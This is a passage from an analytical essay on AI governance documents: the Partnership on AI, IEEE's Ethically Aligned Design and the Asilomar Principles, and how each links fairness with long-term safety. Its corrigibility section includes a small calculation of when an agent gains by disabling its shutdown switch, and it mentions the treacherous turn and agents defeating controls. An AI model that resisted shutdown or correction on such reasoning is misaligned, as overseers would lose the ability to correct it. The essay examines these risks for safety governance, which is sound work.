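The tenets do not contain the words "bias" or "fairness", or any term for General AI or superintelligence. "Inequality" appears only in the preamble, as a world problem that AI might help to solve. The tenets therefore do not even list the two concerns side by side. They also fail the four tests. Their only reason for acting on both concerns is that AI should benefit people, which is too broad to count.

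Broad wording made it easy for competitors to agree. Horvitz felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but while the founders were exchanging drafts he sensed "some legal review going on" at other companies about what the words might mean for business. He did not think anyone felt compromised by the result. But with such broad wording, an outsider can hardly ever show that a member has broken a tenet. Tenet 7, for example, asks for AI that people can understand "for purposes of explaining the technology". The maker of a risk score could publish a general account of how the score works and still refuse to show a defendant like Paul Zilly how it calculated his.

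### Fairness and safety in separate groups

The founders were more specific outside the tenets. In their launch announcement, they promised research on "ethics, fairness, and inclusivity" and, as a separate item, on the technology's trustworthiness, reliability and robustness. That same week, Horvitz described systems that learn from data with hidden biases, which their designers may not notice until somebody points out a bad decision. He suggested that the Partnership might pay outside researchers to find the best ways to detect such biases.

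Terah Lyons, formerly executive secretary of the White House subcommittee, became the Partnership's first executive director. By the time she testified to Congress in April 2018, the Partnership had more than 50 member organisations, and its board seats were divided equally between companies and non-profits. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) listed areas in which the Partnership would develop best practices, from fairness to the "containment" of AI. Containment, a common idea in work on the long-term concerns, means confining a system so that it cannot act outside set limits.

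The Partnership then divided its work into six themes: safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; labor and the economy; collaboration between people and AI; wider social influences; and AI for social good. The first three had working groups by 2018. Lyons associated safety-critical AI with health care and transport, and fairness with loans, jobs and education. This is a workable way to divide tasks, but many systems belong under both themes. For example, a hospital program that misses more heart attacks in women than in men is both unsafe and unfair.

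This plan kept some long-term ideas, though Lyons's examples were doctors and drivers. She wanted safety-critical systems to be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and she wanted AI to work with people to resolve uncertainty about human goals. Both are forms of value alignment.

### Ten requirements for risk scores

The fairness group contributed heavily to one of the Partnership's first public stands. In April 2019, staff and some 30 to 40 member organisations completed the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. They had begun because a California law would have required courts to use such tools when deciding whom to hold before trial. They set out ten requirements:

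| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias | (1) data that measure what the court cares about; (2) measurement and reduction of bias; (3) a separate score for each kind of risk |
| People who use the scores | (4) predictions that are easy to interpret; (5) a stated margin of uncertainty; (6) training |
| Governance | (7) risk thresholds that reflect public policy; (8) open designs and data; (9) records that let defendants challenge a score; (10) regular independent audits |

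The fourth requirement addresses how judges interpret risk scores. A judge could easily assume that the top level of a five-level scale means a risk of 80 to 100 percent. The contributors cited a study of one such scale in which only 35 percent of defendants at the top level had missed court or been rearrested before trial. Even a score with no racial bias could mislead a judge in this way.

Nearly all the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to justify detaining people without an individual hearing, but they disagreed about whether better tools ever could. They thought it might be reasonable to use a tool to release more people automatically. They also wanted officials to compare the tools with both current practice and other reforms, such as court date reminders, which improve attendance.

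This list was much more demanding than the tenets. The contributors did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on every requirement. But they left the future of the tools open, so supporters of risk scores could also accept the list. Within a week, Arnold Ventures, which had helped put pretrial scores into practice, agreed with the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

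The report covers fairness in deployed algorithms and does not discuss future agents. Its first requirement could have led to that discussion, since a tool that predicts arrests instead of crimes has the wrong goal.

Peter Eckersley, who according to his homepage helped convene the contributors, did make a connection of this kind in his own paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). He started from proofs by ethicists that no formal rule for ranking outcomes for a population can satisfy all of our strong moral intuitions. For instance, a rule that maximises total happiness ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. He concluded that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should be uncertain about its objectives rather than follow a strict objective function, meaning a formula that ranks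 every outcome. He also proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty the theorems imply.

He applied this argument to medical decision software, to rigidly rule-based bureaucracies and, in his subtitle, to AGI. The argument gives a single reason for caution about both present and future systems, which the tenets do not. But it was one researcher's argument, and members had not adopted it as policy.

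### A game for testing side effects

Later in 2019 Eckersley worked on side effects, the first of the five problems with the cleaning robot. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests learning agents in an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent can move around the grid and create or destroy cells. It earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal square and one for each red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green cells, but green patterns are often fragile, and a careless agent will wreck them. SafeLife tests whether an agent can learn to leave these patterns alone without being told to.

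To measure the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the board after the agent's run with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some boards change at random, so they averaged over 1,000 successive states in each case. The side effect is

$$d=\mathrm{EMD}\left(\rho_{\text{agent}},\ \rho_{\text{no agent}}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the average density of green cells at each position. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total penalty for rearranging one pattern into the other. Moving a cell *k* squares adds $\tanh(k/5)$, and adding or deleting a cell adds 1. An agent scores about 0.20 for shifting a green cell by one square, 0.76 for shifting it by five, and 1 for destroying it.

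The Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* reports that agents trained only on points did a lot of damage. The researchers then tried a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static boards, an agent tasked with removing red cells removed most of them and spared the green ones, but an agent tasked with building patterns became too cautious to finish. On boards with a growing yellow pattern, the agent first destroyed the cells that made the pattern grow. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this kind of fault for their cleaning robot. In mazes, even a slight penalty kept agents from finding the exit and made them hardly any safer.

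These results show that a simple penalty fails in a simple environment, as its designers expected, but they are little evidence of how a better penalty would perform. SafeLife served near-term safety and was at least intended to address long-term concerns. Wainwright (2020) wrote in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* that avoiding side effects had "both short and long-term implications". The Partnership also planned fairness benchmarks as part of the same programme. SafeLife itself would not help to find an unfair risk score, because software that gives a court such a score is doing exactly the task it was given.

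### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership opened to the public in November 2020, covers more of both concerns. McGregor modelled it on the records that have helped make flying safer (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020). The database holds public reports of cases where AI caused "safety, fairness, or other real world problems". Early entries included the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the arrest of a social media user after software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

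In 2018, the fairness group considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but could not because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all. Because of such disagreements, McGregor left analysis of the incidents to outsiders. A fairness charity and a business consultancy can each apply their own labels to the incidents, and users can search by both sets.

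McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as an event in which AI allegedly played a part in harming someone or something, or in nearly doing so. That covers AI systems of any capability. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count interference with civil liberties as harm, and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Zilly's sentence easily qualifies, because the judge thought he would have given a shorter one without COMPAS.

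The definition requires an event, which excludes parts of both concerns. By 2022, editors had received at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints but had not entered them as incidents, because they knew of no case in which the system had misidentified someone. Critics could still object to the surveillance itself. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category for such reports, the "issue", meaning an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected.

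The limits matter more for future agents. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude forecasts, speculative scenarios and errors that stay inside testing, though a laboratory demonstration of a dangerous flaw could still qualify as an issue. But editors would have nothing to record about an agent like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn until it acted. Aviation learned from its crashes because the industry survived each of them, whereas a record is of little use after a harm that nobody can reverse.

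Even so, the database is the strongest argument for integration through the Partnership's work. It is a shared action that somebody carries out, and it can cover agents as they come into use. The 2026 guide has added the term "AI agent systems". The Responsible AI Collaborative had taken the database over from the Partnership by 2022, and it held more than 1,200 incidents by the time VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) appeared.

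### Access Now resigns

The human rights group Access Now left the Partnership on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. In its letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of member companies. It also wanted firm prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but had concluded that members disagreed too deeply to support such a ban.

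VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported Lyons's reply. She said changing industry practice takes time and the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to a contest for detecting fake videos, in which Facebook and Microsoft took part, and said work on fairness had influenced companies she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful and wasn't always in the best position to take a stance.

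Lyons's reply is hard to assess without the companies' names. It also doesn't resolve a problem with tenet 6, under which members oppose AI that would violate human rights. Access Now believed that facial recognition for mass surveillance violated them, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers. Members had no way under the tenets to decide who was right. A disagreement over a hypothetical future agent would hardly have been easier to settle, since this one was about technology already in use.

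### The Partnership at ten years old

The Partnership had more than 100 members when Access Now left, over half of them non-profit or civic groups, and it has continued to grow. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 13 new partners and a new steering committee for Europe. The Partnership says companies provided 53 percent of that year's revenue and philanthropy the rest. Its partners include Upturn and the AI Now Institute, which had both objected to California's plans for risk scores, as well as the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. Access Now has not returned. In October 2026 the Partnership announced eight more partners, who work on mental health and well-being.

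The Partnership on AI's projects in 2025 included guidelines on collecting demographic data to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and a study of how companies document the effects of large AI models after release. Early in 2026, its website still listed "AI Safety" and "Inclusive Research & Design" as separate areas of work. By October, "Inclusive Research & Design" was no longer listed, possibly because of a reorganisation, and the work may have continued.

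Newer publications from the Partnership on AI deal with AI agents that businesses already use. One found that the software frameworks behind these agents do not consistently produce the records companies need to monitor the agents. The 2019 report had called for similar records of risk scores. A rule requiring systems to keep reliable logs would help defendants challenge decisions and help companies notice when an agent has gone wrong.

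## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

IEEE engineers had been asking for reliable logs since 2016, in a document far longer than the Partnership's tenets. IEEE has more than 400,000 members, and its standards branch developed Wi-Fi. In April 2016 it launched an initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. Havens (2017) explained in *Ethically Aligned Standards* that the initiative's purpose was to give technologists a pragmatic guide to pressing ethical questions. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the roboticist Alan Winfield, who co-chaired one of the committees, welcomed IEEE's international reach because most earlier efforts had been national.

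### Eight committees and 59 issues

IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* as a draft for public comment on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people had worked on it in eight committees, and each committee wrote its own chapter. The chapters cover 59 issues in all, each with some background and one or more "candidate recommendations". IEEE chose the word "candidate" because nothing was final. It warned that committee members might not have reached consensus, and that the text was not a standard, a code of conduct or a statement of policy.

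This arrangement made it easy to include both concerns, because each group had its own chapter and people worried about superintelligence did not have to persuade people worried about privacy. But connections between chapters would appear only if someone looked for them.

The committee on general principles was best placed to consider both deployed algorithms and future agents, since its principles applied to every kind of AI. Its members included researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and from the free-speech group Article 19. They proposed that producers and users register each system, with its intended use, its training data and its "optimization goal/loss function/reward function", meaning the quantity it is designed to increase or reduce. A court could learn from a risk score's entry that the score predicts arrests, not crimes. Outsiders could use the entry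 for a future agent to compare its stated goal with what people want. The same form would serve both concerns, although it could not show whether a system had picked up some other goal in training.

### Bias and the norms of a community

The committee on embedding values had 25 members. Its co-chairs were AJung Moon, who studied robots at the University of British Columbia, and Francesca Rossi, IBM's representative in the Partnership on AI. The committee divided its task into three steps: identify the norms of the community that a system will affect, build those norms into the system, and test whether the result suits the community. It defined a norm as an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain setting. A programmer can write "knock before entering a patient's room" into a hospital robot, but cannot write in a value as abstract as dignity.

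Bias is one of the seven issues in the chapter, and the committee identified several sources of it. A system may sense some people badly, for example by assuming that everyone has two arms. It may respond differently to people of different races or genders, and a robot's appearance can reinforce a stereotype. The committee described a face recognition system that fails on darker skin because its developers trained it only on white faces. It recommended more research and more inclusive design, and wanted every stage, including testing and marketing, to involve people who might be at a disadvantage. Its recommendations on bias did not include comparing error rates between groups, which ProPublica had done for COMPAS.

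The committee's list of vulnerable people includes children, prisoners and ethnic minorities. It also includes passengers in driverless cars and factory workers who share a floor with a 400-pound robot, because they too depend on a machine they cannot overpower. One recommendation therefore covers both fairness and physical safety, at least for machines of the near future.

The reliance on community norms is hard to reconcile with the committee's advice on bias. When values conflict, the committee advised designers to follow the priorities of the larger stakeholder groups. In its discussion of bias, however, it asked them to pay special attention to vulnerable or under-represented groups. Suppose a block of flats has 1,000 residents, and its door camera recognises 900 of them instantly but often fails on the 100 with the darkest skin. If most residents care only about speed, the first piece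 of advice favors keeping the camera and the second favors replacing it. The committee asked designers to state their reasons openly, which would make their choice visible to others but would not determine which advice to follow.

One of the papers it cited makes the difficulty worse. Tolga Bolukbasi and his co-authors had studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, according to the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Subtracting one vector from another gives a relationship between two words. In embeddings from news articles, they found that

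$$\vec{\text{man}}-\vec{\text{woman}}\approx\vec{\text{programmer}}-\vec{\text{homemaker}}$$

To correct this, they found a direction $\vec{g}$, of length 1, that represents gender. They then removed it from the vector $\vec{w}$ of any word that ought to be neutral:

$$\vec{w}\,'=\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

The software had correctly learned from the articles a pattern in how people write, and someone had to decide that the pattern should be disregarded.

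The committee hoped that machines might one day learn human values from experience, much as a child does. A machine that learned this way from a prejudiced community would learn its prejudice too. A future agent that inferred its goals by watching people, an approach Russell and colleagues had suggested, would have the same problem. This is probably the document's deepest link between concerns about deployed algorithms and concerns about future agents, but the committee discussed bias and value learning separately, without connecting them.

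### Objectives, shutdown and review boards

Only six people wrote the chapter on General AI and superintelligence. The co-chairs were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of MIRI, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The other four included Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had written about confining dangerous AI.

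| | Embedding values | General AI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 pages | 7 pages |
| Works cited | Robot ethics, disability rights, biased data | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, MIRI papers, members' own work |
| Main fault | The system does not fit the norms of the people it affects | The system pursues a goal that somebody stated badly |
| Main remedy | Involve those people in design | Choose methods that make the system easy to align and correct |
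| Who checks | Regulators and other third parties | A review board at the organisation |

The General AI committee argued that a badly stated goal becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. It asked every research team to help work on the known problems, make systems whose reasoning people can follow, and build secure places to test them. It also wanted systems to fail gracefully in unfamiliar conditions and to be corrigible, meaning they let operators shut them down or change them.

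A small calculation shows why corrigibility needs special effort. Suppose an agent expects a reward *R* for finishing its task and nothing if somebody switches it off first. The chance of that is *p*, and disabling the switch would cost the agent *c*. The agent gains by disabling it whenever

$$pR > c$$

If the reward is 100 and the chance of a shutdown is 5 percent, any method that sacrifices less than 5 of the reward is worthwhile. A more capable agent will usually find methods that sacrifice less.

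*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI and his co-authors that the committee cited, examined an obvious remedy: compensating the agent for a shutdown with exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. The agent would then have no reason to disable the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working, and would let it break if repairs reduced its reward even slightly. Soares and his co-authors knew of no proposal that met all their requirements, so the committee was recommending a property that nobody yet knew how to build into an agent.

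The committee also argued that safety may be hard to add later. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, which saved memory. But a careless program could copy too much text and overwrite whatever came next in memory, and attackers were still using this weakness decades later. The committee feared a similar result if developers built a powerful system first and thought about its goals afterwards. It noted that natural selection had produced brains by trial and error, that nobody could easily redesign a brain to be trustworthy, and that AI produced by a similar process might be as hard to align.

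The committee advised making systems "safe by design". A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators is not safe by design in this sense, even if restrictions prevent it from doing so. The committee regarded confinement, alarms and monitors as a second line of defence.

IEEE recommended that projects aiming at very capable systems have review boards of impartial experts who would follow the work from the beginning. A system that did far better than expected, rapidly improved itself or resisted correction would trigger a special review. The committee also wanted laboratories to share safety research freely and to be more careful about publishing other results. Its last recommendation was Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

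### Two common good principles

Neither chapter refers to the other, and their source lists do not overlap. The committees worked so separately that both recommended a "common good principle" but meant different things by it. In the General AI chapter it is Bostrom's rule about superintelligence, while in the values chapter it is a guide to resolving disagreements between stakeholders, taken from a 1992 article by four ethicists.

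Bourgon sat on both committees, so separate membership does not fully explain this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was also on the values committee. Sharing a member evidently did not prevent the problem when each committee had its own chapter to finish.

Both committees wrote about alignment but meant slightly different things by it. The General AI committee usually wrote of aligning a system with its operators' interests. The values committee meant alignment with a community's norms, and it sometimes preferred the word "compatibility" because people expect different behavior from machines than from each other. For instance, people might expect a robot to destroy itself to save a person.

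The difference matters for a risk score because the operator is a court and the community includes defendants. A score that gave judges what they wanted could still treat defendants unfairly. The General AI committee recognized that operators might have bad intentions, and asked for designs whose good results would not depend on the operators' virtue. But it had also asked for systems that let operators modify them, which a bad operator could exploit. A fuller exchange with the values committee might have helped, because that committee's main subject was whose wishes a machine should follow.

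### Transparency and black boxes

Most of the committees called for transparency. They wanted people to find out different things, and at different times.

| Committee | What people should be able to find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Why a system acted as it did, if necessary from a recorder like an aircraft's | Mainly after an accident |
| Embedding values | What a robot is about to do, and what caused a fault | During use and afterwards |
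| Methods for research and design | What data and components a system uses, and its limits | From the developers' documents |
| Law | The facts and rules behind a government's decision | When somebody challenges it |
| General AI | Whether a system will avoid dangerous faults, even if its abilities suddenly grow | Before it can do harm |

The law committee's version would have helped Paul Zilly. The committee wanted defendants, their lawyers and the courts to have access to all the data a government's AI uses or generates. It also opposed any government use of a system that could not account for its risk scores.

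A recorder is the most promising action here for both deployed algorithms and future agents, and it resembles the records that the Partnership later called for. Investigators can learn from its log after a harmful decision, but for very capable agents, the General AI committee also wanted developers to understand a system well enough to prevent such a decision. Engineers could build the recorder in 2016, but that understanding required new research.

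The values committee's discussion of trust also applies to both deployed algorithms and future agents. The committee cited an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot through a building during what seemed to be a fire, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. It recommended that systems tell users when their confidence changes, and that designers prevent people from using a system outside known safe conditions. A judge may trust a score too much for the same reasons that an operator trusts an agent too much, but the committee again wrote mainly about robots and did not spell out the wider application.

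The passage on black-box components, by the committee on methods for research and design, comes closest to giving a common reason. Programmers often use ready-made components that they do not fully understand, and deep learning had added many more of these. The committee thought that, for the foreseeable future, developers would be unable to guarantee that such systems always work as intended. People who use them therefore risk "errors, biases and harms" that nobody has foreseen or detected. This argument is specific enough to pass the first test, because developers who do not understand a component can miss a discriminatory rule in it as easily as a dangerous goal.

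The sources for the passage cover only deployed algorithms. They include work on investigating algorithms and a computer science paper on certifying and removing disparate impact, which is treatment that is unequal in its effects. The paper's method checks whether other data about people reveal their race or sex. If they do, a model could discriminate without being given either. An outsider can run this check without examining the model's inner workings, which is the kind of indirect validation the committee recommended.

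The two committees also differed on how far to accept systems that engineers did not fully understand. The methods committee would allow these black boxes if engineers used "extraordinary caution". The General AI committee wanted teams to choose, from the start, a design approach that would make their systems easy to align, which might rule out some black boxes altogether.

The committees could also have shared a system of review, since their chapters, only a page apart, each proposed parts of one. The methods committee proposed ethics boards for engineering research and an independent international body to certify products. The General AI committee proposed its own boards, which were to consider the widest possible range of safety and ethical issues. A board that did so would almost certainly have to consider discrimination.

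The draft has no rule for competing claims comparable to the one in the fourth test. The values committee discussed conflicts between values within a single machine, but no committee ranked the 59 issues or advised companies that had the resources to address only some of them.

### From the draft to the First Edition

IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on the 2016 draft and published version 2 in December 2017. Futurism's *The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Issues Guide on AI Ethics* reported that five new committees had joined the original eight. Their subjects included emotional machines, public policy and classical ethics. Explore AI Ethics' *IEEE* (2017) reported more than 250 contributors and over 100 recommendations. Version 2 kept the chapter on General AI and superintelligence and drew more than 300 pages of comments.

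IEEE published the First Edition in 2019. According to The Institute's *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), thousands of experts had given feedback over the three years. This edition kept the chapter on embedding values but dropped those on General AI and superintelligence and on autonomous weapons. Since the autonomous weapons chapter was also dropped, doubts about superintelligence were probably not the only reason for the cuts.

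Because of this change, the 2016 draft is the better evidence that IEEE took the long-term concerns seriously. The change also shows a weakness of separate chapters, which is that an editor can remove one without disturbing the others. The argument about badly stated goals would have been harder to remove if it had run through the chapters on values and methods.

### A standard for bias and a standard for failure

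IEEE always intended the document to lead to formal standards, which companies can adopt voluntarily and customers can require in contracts. By December 2016 it had approved three projects: P7000, on dealing with ethical concerns during design; P7001, on transparency; and P7002, on data privacy. It has since published all three as standards. More projects followed, and IEEE credited the first two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* and members of the initiative with inspiring the series. Anyone could join the working groups for free.

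The bias standard, IEEE 7003, took seven years. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published* gives January 2025 as the publication date, though the standard's official number is 7003-2024. The standard is still active, and the document is free. According to IEEE (2024), it includes criteria for choosing the data that developers use to check for bias, guidelines on stating where an algorithm is valid, and ways to keep users from misreading an algorithm's results, such as by mistaking correlation for causation.

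The working group organised the standard around a "Bias Profile". IEEE says developers should use productive bias well and reduce harmful bias that contributes to inequality. An example of productive bias would be a hospital program that deliberately gives more weight to symptoms common in women because doctors tend to miss them. The standard is more exact than the 2016 chapter, which mostly asked designers to be aware of bias and to consult the people it affects.

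The standard for fail-safe design, IEEE 7009, came out slightly earlier. A participant in some of the working group's meetings, who signed as mu, announced it to a mailing list as "just-issued" while the bias standard was still open for comment. The project aimed to give engineers procedures for measuring and certifying how safely autonomous and semi-autonomous systems fail, on a scale from weak to strong.

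Standard-setting formally separated the concerns further, with one numbered standard for bias and another for failure. This was sensible because narrow subjects are easier to measure. The committee on general principles had wanted standards with "measurable, testable levels" of transparency, and the same goal suits other subjects. An engineer can measure error rates for two groups, or the time a machine takes to stop, but cannot measure benefit to humanity. Narrow standards are also easier to finish, though even one of these took seven years.

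The drawback of separate standards for bias and fail-safe design is that a company may adopt one and ignore the other. The committee on methods had already observed that technologists feel responsible for the safety of their work but often pass wider social issues to other departments. A firm organised like that could give the fail-safe standard to its engineers and the bias standard to its lawyers, although the two work better together. Suppose a developer has tested a risk score only in large cities. Under the bias standard, the developer would state that limit. If a rural court used the score anyway, fail-safe software might refuse to produce a number and refer the case to a person. The combination would protect defendants, and it is close to what the General AI committee meant by failing gracefully in unfamiliar conditions.

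Corrigibility is harder to standardise. An engineer testing an emergency stop on a factory robot can assume that the robot is not trying to defeat it. The General AI committee was worried about agents that would try to defeat such controls, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

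## The Asilomar Principles of January 2017

Three weeks after IEEE published its draft, several people who had worked on it, including Rossi, Mallah and Tallinn, met other researchers at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Future of Life Institute organised the meeting as a sequel to its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the name had since become shorthand for scientists regulating themselves.

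The main conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) gives the programme and lists 157 participants, one of whom appears only as a question mark. Friday covered mostly economics, Saturday human-level AI and superintelligence, and Sunday morning law, policy and ethics. The participants included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk, as well as Yann LeCun of Facebook and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

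### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers started with existing reports, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI, looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. They surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the set heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added some principles, improved others and sometimes produced several competing versions of one. The organisers then asked all attendees which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent.

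In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, described the principles as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, including IEEE's and the White House's. The drawback of looking for overlaps between documents is that it keeps the topics they share but drops any reason that only one of them gives, such as the White House subcommittee's reason for treating fairness and safety together.

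The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the group discussions in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes". A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led his table to answers that seemed obvious afterwards, but Alexander heard that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

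### What the 90 percent threshold did to the wording

If all 157 people voted, 16 objectors were enough to remove a principle. Drafters therefore needed wording that almost nobody would reject, and every specific commitment was a risk. Suppose that 4 percent of attendees object to any given commitment, and that different people object to different ones. The support for a principle with *k* commitments is then

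$$S=(1-0.04)^k$$

Support would be 96 percent for a principle with one commitment, 92 percent for two and 88 percent for three. On these invented numbers, attendees would have accepted a principle that AI should benefit everybody but rejected one that courts must test risk scores for racial bias, publish the results and stop using any score that fails. In practice the same people often object to several commitments, so support would fall more slowly.

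Some strong wording still passed the threshold. Under principle 10, designers should ensure that people can be "assured" of a system's alignment with human values. Bengio told Conn for *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (2017) that he thought this might be impossible and would have preferred something like "we'll do our best", but he still signed the principles.

A much lower threshold makes it easier to include detailed principles, but the list can then contain statements that most participants reject. At a 2025 summit for the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar meeting, biotechnology experts accepted any statement that at least 10 percent of attendees endorsed, and produced 27, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Under that rule, 16 of the 157 people at the AI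 conference could have added a detailed principle on bias, even if the other 141 opposed it.

Voting on principles one at a time also did not rank them by importance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he was "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because some principles mattered much more than others and the list did not reflect this. A rule for competing claims, the hardest of the four tests, would have needed 90 percent support from a group that included both Weld and Bostrom.

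### The principles under their three headings

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begins with five principles on "Research Issues". Researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence (1), and investors in AI should also fund work on making it beneficial (2). Researchers should talk to policymakers (3), trust and cooperate with one another (4), and avoid a race in which teams cut corners on safety (5). Principle 2 includes sample questions on robust systems, automation, the law, and the values and legal status that AI should have. One research budget could therefore serve both fairness and long-term concerns, although none of the questions is about biased algorithms. The word "fair" appears once in the 23 principles, describing legal systems in the question about the law.

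The thirteen principles on "Ethics and Values" cover most of the ground between deployed algorithms and future agents.

| No. | Subject | What signatories want |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Safety | Systems that are safe and secure for as long as they operate, verifiably so where feasible |
| 7 | Failure transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm |
| 8 | Judicial transparency | A satisfactory explanation, open to human audit, whenever an autonomous system is involved in a court's decision |
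| 9 | Responsibility | Designers who help to shape the moral consequences of advanced AI |
| 10 | Value alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values |
| 11 | Human values | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal privacy | A right for people to see and control the data they generate |
| 13 | Liberty and privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty when AI processes personal data |
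| 14 | Shared benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
| 15 | Shared prosperity | A broad distribution of the wealth that AI creates |
| 16 | Human control | Human choice about how and whether to delegate decisions |
| 17 | Non-subversion | No use of highly advanced AI to undermine civic life |
| 18 | Arms race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |

The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the Asilomar Principles, which were published eight months after *Machine Bias*. The rights in principle 11 presumably include equal treatment, but readers have to infer this.

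Principle 8, on judicial transparency, comes closest, since the best-known fairness case concerned a court's risk score. It might have helped Paul Zilly a little, because somebody competent could have audited an explanation of his score, though that person need not have been Zilly or his lawyer. An explanation of one score also does not show how errors are distributed across groups. GeekWire reported that the principles required AI to be auditable by human authorities, but the principle on audits covers only courts.

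The last five principles have their own heading, "Longer-term Issues". Because there is no consensus on the upper limits of AI, people should avoid strong assumptions about them (19). They should plan for advanced AI, which could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth" (20). Precautions against AI's risks, especially catastrophic ones, must be proportionate to the expected impact of those risks (21). Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict control (22), and people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity (23).

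None of the five longer-term principles refers to the other eighteen. Within days, Bill Hibbard, who had wanted more disclosure from the White House, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) that principles 7 and 8 were much too narrow if principles 19 and 20 were right about how much AI might change. He argued that many actions of advanced systems would be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so an explanation after a visible harm would not be enough.

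Principle 21 is the closest to a rule for weighing competing claims. It calls for planning for all AI risks in proportion to their expected impact, so a planner could in theory use it to compare a biased score with human extinction. The signatories had not agreed, however, on what to count as impact. Lin doubted that the comparison would work. He imagined a danger to everyone on Earth with a probability of 0.000001 percent. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives. If the planner also counts a thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the expected loss is 10 million lives, which is more than almost any present harm.

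### Four principles that could apply to both kinds of system

Principles 6, 7 and 16 apply to AI of any capability, and principle 10 would if it were worded a little differently.

Principle 6 is easy to apply to a car or a hospital robot. Applying it to a risk score requires a broad idea of safety that includes protection from unjust imprisonment. The principle requires verification only "where applicable and feasible", so developers don't have to verify a system when nobody knows how to, which may be the case for a very capable agent.

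Principle 7 has a better claim to serve both concerns. Alexander reported that opacity came up repeatedly at the conference. For example, a prisoner refused parole might learn that nobody could ever find out why. Alexander wrote that the problem grows as systems become more powerful, because people who cannot see what a superintelligence is "really thinking" cannot rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn. This is a common reason, as the first test requires, but it appears in his account of the talks and not in the principle, which applies only once a system has caused harm. By then it may be too late to correct an agent that has escaped control, though a parole score could still be corrected.

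Under principle 16, on human control, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems. The judge in Wisconsin chose to use COMPAS, so the court complied with the principle, and Zilly still received a longer sentence. With a future agent, the important question would be whether people could take a decision back after delegating it, which the principle does not cover.

The Value Alignment principle applies only to "highly autonomous" systems, so it does not cover COMPAS, which gave judges a risk score and had almost no autonomy. Two signatories objected to this limit.

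### How signatories read the text

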